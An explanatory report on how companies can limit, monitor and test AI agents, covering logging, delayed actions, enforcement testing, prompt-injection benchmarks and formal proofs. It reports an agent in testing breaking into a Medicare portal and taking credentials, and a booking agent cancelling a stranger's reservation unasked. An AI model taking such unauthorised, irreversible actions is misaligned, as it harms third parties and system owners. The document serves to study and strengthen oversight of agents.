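The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping unified logs of all exchanges between agents, denying agents write access to those logs, and having a person review any request to delete them. They warn that an agent's long reasoning and large inputs can make logs bulky and repetitive. A short record of each action, with a reference to the full text stored elsewhere, would be easier to search and expose less confidential data.

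### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in internal training and testing was researching public spending on medicines. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

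| Australian date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and copies public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
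| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The notice came 84 days after the access, counting from the US date. The difference is trivial here, but two logs that put the same event on different days can mislead an investigator, so records should include their time zone.

OpenAI found the access when it reviewed past runs after the Hugging Face incident. By then there was probably no agent left to stop. The government's systems hadn't detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why.

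OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email. A named emergency contact at each organisation would have prevented much of that delay, but not the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

The email notice said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But in a statement later in September, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. The model had also written files to the server. OpenAI said no individual patient records were accessed.

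Such credentials remain unsafe after the agent's run ends. OpenAI can revoke the tokens it issued to its own agents, but only Services Australia can replace credentials from its portal. In another case from the same review, agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system, which OpenAI also couldn't cancel. In such cases the owner needs prompt, accurate notice before it can withdraw access.

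OpenAI has since apologised and changed its monitoring. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said the alarm had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials are to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but the review doesn't create a duty to report.

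### The gym booking that the agent couldn't undo

An Australian man identified as Andrew had an easier time detecting what his agent had done, because the agent told him. He was using OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to book a gym class, and asked whether it could move him up from fourth on the waiting list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent found the booking system didn't check who was entitled to cancel a reservation. The agent tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list.

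NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that Andrew hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone from the list. He asked it to put the person back, but it had no way to do so. Stopping the agent at that point would have protected the other people on the list, but it would not have restored the person already removed.

The booking system should have refused the cancellation because the reservation belonged to someone else. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate responded by recommending that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users. Approval would have helped here if the approval request had clearly shown that the agent was about to cancel a stranger's reservation.

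### Delayed and reversible actions

Software can also delay an action so that staff have time to stop it before it does harm. Suppose renewal notices wait ten minutes in an outbox that the company controls. If staff notice a fault four minutes after the assistant submits a bad notice and need one more minute to block the outbox, they can still cancel the notice. The delay has to be longer than the time needed to detect the fault and act on it. In the Medicare case, detection took about 54 days, so no practical delay would have been long enough.

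Other actions can take effect at once if the system keeps what it needs to reverse them:

| Action | How to allow for a mistake | What may remain after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Change a contract record | Keep the previous version | Decisions people made using the wrong version |
| Remove someone from a waiting list | Keep the entry and its position | A class that took place in the meantime |
| Send a renewal notice | Hold it briefly before sending | Anything the customer read after its release |
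| Pay a supplier | Hold the payment until a later check | Money that has already left the account |
| Disclose a confidential discount | No reliable way; block it beforehand | The recipient's knowledge and copies |

Delays slow down work, so the company should reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse. An account manager may accept a ten-minute delay for a renewal notice but not for every database query. A delay is useless if nobody checks the queue or if the agent can release its own messages.

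The company should keep old versions and backups where the agent can't access them with its credentials. A person or a separate program should make repairs using an account that the agent can't use. The company can then withdraw all of the agent's access and still be able to correct its own records.

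## Testing whether the controls hold

A company may not discover that its shutdown command or backups don't work until it needs them. To find out earlier, somebody has to attempt a forbidden action and check whether it takes effect, because settings and diagrams show only what the company intended. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a design coverage score that reaches its maximum once every listed item has a control assigned to it, even if that control only keeps an audit record. The paper notes that only a runtime test can show whether the control fires during an attack.

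### Paths first, then verdicts

The tests need a made-up customer, a company-owned mailbox and a copy of the production settings. They also need strong isolation, because an agent under test may look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that the test environment must be more secure than the target and the agent must not have access to the right answers.

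Testers should start with the list of paths through which the agent can act. On each path, they should attempt an action that a test rule forbids, then check that it fails and that the log records the denial. This comes first because blocking an action on one path does little good if the agent can complete it through another.

Next, testers replay calls whose correct outcome they already know. Errico attaches a test to each of the specification's nine requirements. To test blocking, for example, the tester sets a rule that denies an action, submits a matching action, and confirms that the action did not run and that a receipt exists. Another test submits a series of actions to confirm that the engine receives the history.

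A script should submit the test calls, because a model may decline to make the forbidden ones, and its refusal would look like a working control. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) uses scripted requests to test eight security properties of MCP-style systems. The results show what happens when a harmful request arrives, but not how likely a model is to make one.

For the renewals assistant, with a dummy customer whose confidential discount is 18%, the script might include these actions:

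| Scripted action | Right result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Email the customer's renewal date | It arrives | Test mailbox |
| Email "Your contract ends on 18 March" | It arrives | Test mailbox |
| Email the 18% discount | Nothing arrives | Test mailbox, then the receipt |
| Email a total that sandbox code calculated from the discount | Nothing arrives | Test mailbox, then the receipt |
| Look up a second customer | No record comes back | Database query log |
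| Change one word of an approved email and send it | Nothing arrives | Test mailbox, then the approval log |

The email about 18 March is harmless but resembles a violation. To test for false positives, Zheng and colleagues included actions like this in the 190 runs they used to compare ActPlane with other systems.

The last column starts with the effect because an engine's log can contain a denial that the host ignored. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which a security evaluation is fully reproducible but its own labels partly define the outcome it reports. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) avoids relying on the engine's verdict by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did.

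### Breaking the checker

The company should then stop the policy engine and submit an action that the engine would normally permit. If the action takes effect, the system fails open. A forbidden action is a poor choice for this test because another layer might block it and hide the fault.

The engine can fail in other ways, and each deserves its own test:

- The answer arrives after the deadline, or is malformed.
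- The engine restarts while a call is waiting.
- The store for receipts is full.
- A customer record arrives without its security label.

In the last case, Errico requires the system to assign the highest sensitivity to data it can't classify. If the mailing company in the earlier example had followed that rule, its service would have blocked the unlabelled total.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) includes a test policy type that returns fixed results. Because ACS leaves enforcement to the host, it is worth using this policy type to force a "deny" and check whether the host enforces it.

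### Every platform and hand-over

Passing a test on one platform is no evidence that a control works on another. For example, a Claude Code hook that works on a laptop may never run in a cloud session. The company has to repeat all the tests everywhere the assistant runs.

The hand-over to the mailing company needs its own tests, and the mailing company has to agree to them. The first company can send an approved notice with one word changed, then a notice labeled confidential. It can ask the mailing company to stall its own check while a notice waits. It can also revoke the assistant's token and measure how long the mailing company keeps accepting the assistant's calls. If the mailing company refuses to take part, the first company should record those controls as untested and limit what it sends.

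### Harmless work blocked and time added

A check that blocks everything would pass every test in which the agent attempts a forbidden action, so the company also has to run ordinary renewals with the checks on and off and count how many succeed each way. Replaying old recordings takes less work but can mislead. Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a block can change what the agent proposes next, so recordings made without the check may not predict what happens with it. An agent might recover after one refusal or waste the rest of the run trying variants of the same call.

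A test also needs enough harmless runs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Kekatos and colleagues measured a 29.3% false-alarm rate on only 123 harmless runs, so the 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%, which is too wide to plan staffing around.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures delay as a latency ratio, the mean time per run with the check divided by the mean time without it. If a renewal takes an average of 40 seconds without checks and 46 seconds with them, the ratio is 1.15. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* holds the backend, inputs and responses fixed when it measures overhead, so that other differences don't distort the comparison. Because an average can hide the slowest calls, testers on a platform that lets a call through when its check takes longer than one second should also count how many checks exceed that limit.

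### After an update

A new tool may add a path, a platform update may reset a default, and a new model may attempt actions the old one never tried. Scripted tests of fixed rules don't depend on the model, so they can run automatically after every change. After a model update, the company should also repeat the live renewals and any test that involves a classifier. Alongside ACS, Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source framework for repeatable tests of agents against a company's own policies. ASSERT scores an agent's behavior, so the company still needs separate tests of whether an enforcement point can stop the agent.

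### What public benchmarks measure

Much of the research on agent defences uses AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. The original has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes each case as a user's request paired with an instruction planted where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, fixed code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the attack succeeded. Researchers can insert a control before the tools run, as *StepGuard* (2026) does, and measure both successful attacks and completed tasks.

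*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models have saturated fixed benchmarks of this kind since autumn 2025. A low attack success rate may therefore result from the model's own resistance and be weak evidence that the control works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that fixed attack sets also overstate protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

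AgentDyn, one of the successors, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, classifies only 18 of those 60 requests as fully specified. In 12, the agent has to work out which action to take, which makes it hard to write narrow rules in advance. *AutoDojo* also cites a result for CaMeL on AgentDyn in which no attacks succeeded but the agent completed no tasks either, so the attack figure alone would wrongly suggest a perfect defence.

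Other successors are better suited to testing enforcement points:

- *GatewayBench* (2026) compares MCP gateways on security, efficiency and ability to complete work. It has 524 tasks in six domains and adds irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118, taken from 251 real servers.
- *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* covers centralised and gateway designs, as well as unmodified servers from third parties.
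- *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) generates policy test cases and counts an attack as successful if even one forbidden call runs before the first block. That is the right standard for email, because blocking a second message doesn't recall the first.
- *ADR* (2026) draws on the work of Uber's security team and includes breaches of company policy that involve no attack. It tests detection, however, and not blocking.

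None of these appears to test work that passes from one company's platform to another's. *MCPHunt* (2026) comes closest. It follows data between several trustworthy MCP servers, so it can reveal a leak that needs no attacker, like that of the discounted total. But it doesn't appear to involve a second company's agent with its own rules. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) introduces SafeClawArena, which includes data that crosses a boundary but apparently not a hand-over between platforms.

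A company also can't fill this gap by combining scores from different benchmarks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey that compares 11 benchmarks, identifies differences between test environments as a central obstacle to comparing results. So the renewals company has to write its own test of the hand-over.

### What 344 blocked attacks prove

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in its comparison with auto mode. Suppose its true miss rate on such runs is *p* and the runs are independent. The probability of no misses in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

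*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/344) ≈ 0.0087, or about 0.9%.

If a test produces no misses, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of the same size would produce at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

| Attacks tested, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 344 | 0.9% |
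| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 344 runs would have raised the bound to about 1.4%.

The runs were probably not independent. Sistla and colleagues took 199 of them from a benchmark with four hidden tasks, and the other 145 from one with 81. If a control tends to block every version of an attack or none, the effective sample size is closer to 85 than to 344, and the bound rises to about 3.5%.

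The bound also applies only to cases like those tested, which exclude runs that Tether can't model. Even for the cases it covers, the bound is somewhat optimistic because the researchers had refined the policy on benchmark runs. They did count any run that timed out as allowed, and a company should do the same in its own tests.

Repeated findings of zero successful attacks may also mean that the test was weak. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an automatic search for attacks made no progress against most combinations of model and defence, and rightly does not treat this as evidence of protection.

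### Generated workflows

People who write tests by hand tend to try the routes they already thought of when they built the control. Sistla and colleagues instead generated tests for Tether's tracing layer, which translates commands into actions:

1. Software generates a workflow at random. A sensitive file might pass through two temporary files into a report, which the agent then tries to upload.
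2. The policy engine receives this workflow directly as a list of actions. Its decision and the resulting labels serve as the right answer.
3. The software also turns the workflow into a real script. For each copy, it picks at random from many methods, such as an ordinary copy command, a chain of programs or a transfer inside the kernel.
4. Tether runs the script, and the software compares the decision and labels with the right answer.

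If the two differ, the tracing layer has missed or misread an action. Nobody has to work out each correct answer by hand, so the researchers could run a great many tests. The renewals company could run a smaller version by generating different ways for the discount to reach an email (written in words, included in a total, or passed through a spreadsheet) and checking that the label is still attached each time.

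The researchers also had an agent attack Tether on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers repaired the gaps it found. Ten tasks are too few for the final zero to be more than weak evidence that the controls hold, but the repairs are lasting improvements.

### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof can cover every possible sequence of actions, which no set of tests can do. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other properties, that Tether's policy never lets Secret data enter the agent's context if none was there at the start. A language model drafted the proofs and the Lean software checked them, so a mistake by the model would lead to a rejected proof, not a false guarantee. If a property doesn't hold, the search for a proof can produce a counterexample, a series of permitted actions that violates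 the property, which helps the policy's author find the faulty rule.

These proofs assume that the labels are right and that the stated property is what the company wants. They also rely on the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the temporary file layer, the network proxy and Lean's compiler. An error in any of these could let an attack through without making the proof wrong. The generated workflows test only the tracing layer.

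Deciding what to prove can also be hard. Under a strict definition, nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's data, but a useful assistant breaks that rule whenever it answers an outsider's question. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proposes comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but a model that never obeys planted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing by planting text that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

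For example, suppose an assistant is meant to send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If planted text makes it send the calendar, the assistant does not fail, because an ordinary request would have had the same result. If the planted text also makes it send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because the reference agent would not send that code in response to any email.

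Dongol used Isabelle, another proof checker, to settle the question for 25 small example agents. A more general theorem covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. With this monitor, any fixed plan is relatively secure, provided that each planted instruction causes a single call and the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The renewals assistant has to send an email after reading the record, so it could use this defence only if the host kept the notes field away from the model.

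Two of the examples support the earlier advice about approvals. If an approval covers any use of the email tool, planted text can make the agent use it up on an email that sends private data. Approving only the exact email prevents that leak, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

The framework does not cover harmful actions that leak nothing, multi-agent systems, or tools whose reply depends on the call. A monitor that denies every call also counts as secure, so an agent that has been proven secure still needs a separate test of whether it completes its tasks.

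### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether a product meets a specification. In Errico's scheme, a product must satisfy six core requirements before its vendor may call it compliant, and the other three requirements are only recommended. A vendor may claim partial conformance if it lists the requirements the product meets. The tests are short written procedures, so a buyer can repeat them.

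Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* covers the toolkit that includes ACS, and it supplies nine files of automated tests. The lowest conformance level requires the software to intercept every tool call before it runs and to deny an action if the evaluation fails. To claim conformance, an organisation runs the tests itself, provides a link to the results, and names a contact and at least one deployment, which can be a trial. Passing results show that the software can behave correctly, but not that a particular customer has connected all its tools to it.

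The level also depends on the programming language. Microsoft rates its Python version as Advanced, the highest of three levels, and its Rust and Go versions as Baseline, the lowest. It puts the .NET version at the middle level but lists tests for only the policy engine and identity, although that level also requires control of MCP tool calls. A buyer should therefore ask for the result of each test file, not just the level.

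Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the toolkit with another framework and counts some requirements as met even though it marks them as partial. It is labeled as an internal self-assessment, not a certification or outside audit.

### An acceptance list

An administrator or vendor can usually show everything in the "Configured" column on a screen. The company should accept a control only after seeing the evidence in the last column, along with the date, platform and software version of the test.

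| Control | Configured | Shown to block |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Every listed path has an enforcement point | A forbidden test action failed on each path, and an independent log contains no effect |
| Rules | The rules are loaded and the engine is not in a log-only mode | Scripted forbidden calls had no effect, and harmless lookalikes went through |
| Data labels | Confidential fields have labels | A total calculated from the discount stayed inside, and so did unlabelled data |
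| Sandbox | Outside connections are off | An attempted connection from inside failed |
| Identity | Tokens are short-lived and limited to one customer | A token failed for a second customer, at another service and after it expired |
| Approval | Unusual offers need a person's approval | The host refused a changed email, a reused approval and an expired one |
| Failure of the check | The setting is "fail closed" | A normally permitted call failed while the engine was down, late or restarting |
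| Hand-over | The contract names the partner's duties | The partner refused an altered notice, and sent nothing while its own check was stalled |
| Shutdown | A prepared command exists | Every platform refused the agent's calls within the agreed time |
| Receipts | Logging is on | Each denial above has a receipt with a valid signature |
| Harmless work | Limits exist for blocked renewals and added delay | Live runs with all checks on stayed within both limits |
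| Updates | A schedule for repeat tests exists | The latest results are newer than the last change to any model, tool or platform |
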